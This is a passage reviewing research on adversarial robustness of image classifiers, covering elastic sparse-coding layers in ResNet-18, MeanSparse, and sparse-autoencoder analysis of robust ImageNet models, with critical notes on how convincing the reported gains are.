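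In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced the convolutional layers of ResNet-18 with layers that approximate their input as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns. On CIFAR-10, this made the network more resistant to random noise than an ordinary ResNet-18, but a multi-step attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. Tuning the penalty that makes the sum sparse raised the accuracy only to 0.13%.

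Hou and colleagues then changed how the layers measure approximation error. Ordinary sparse coding uses squared error, so a few large errors can dominate the result. Their elastic layers also include absolute error, which reduces the influence of those large errors. They combined both kinds of layer with several existing adversarial training methods, including the four below.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, ordinary layers | Robust accuracy, sparse-coding layers | Robust accuracy, elastic layers |
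|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 42.14% | 43.70% | 52.90% |
| TRADES-2.0 | 36.40% | 34.90% | 47.20% |
| PORT | 55.14% | 54.00% | 56.30% |
| HAT | 53.16% | 54.30% | 59.07% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Sparse coding alone made little difference, raising robust accuracy in two cases and lowering it in the other two. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new error measure, so the improvement is weak evidence that sparsity itself makes the classifier robust. Elastic layers also outperformed sparse-coding layers on CIFAR-100 (26.30% against 21.60%) and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (36.30% against 30.90%).

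Most of the scores for the new layers are multiples of 0.1%, which would be consistent with a test on 1,000 images. If so, chance could easily produce the gain of about 1 percentage point with PORT, but not the gain of about 11 points with PGD-AT.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the elastic layers merely hide useful gradients from an attacker. They replaced the gradient of the step that sets small coefficients to zero with a simpler one, a standard way of adapting an attack to such a step. At 8/255, accuracy was 53.20% under the adapted attack and 53.29% under the usual one. This agreement gives only limited reassurance, because the usual multi-step attack can miss many successful perturbations on these networks. At 32/255, the HAT network had 13.69% accuracy under the usual attack and 2.10% under AutoAttack. The adapted attack may have similar weaknesses, so a stronger one could still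 lower the reported robustness.

Another method, *MeanSparse* (2024), adds sparsity after adversarial training. It places an operator before each activation function to remove small variations around a feature's average over the training set. Each channel has its own average and typical spread, and a shared setting determines how much variation to remove. The stated aim is to improve robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy.

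Such an operator has zero slope over the range it blocks, so a gradient-based attack can stall there even if a slightly larger change would succeed. An adapted attack is therefore important for judging small gains. One such attack caused a drop of about 2 percentage points for a RobustBench entry, which is larger than the difference between the two best networks in the CIFAR-10 table above.

Sparse structure can also appear in robust networks that have no such layers. Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the internal features of ImageNet classifiers from a small number of learned patterns. With 8, 16 or 32 patterns at a time, the reconstructions were more accurate when the classifier's adversarial training included generated images, and more accurate still when the classifier also learned to match a diffusion model. Both changes also improved robustness. The experiment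 did not vary sparsity separately, so simpler internal features could be a by-product of the training that made these classifiers robust.
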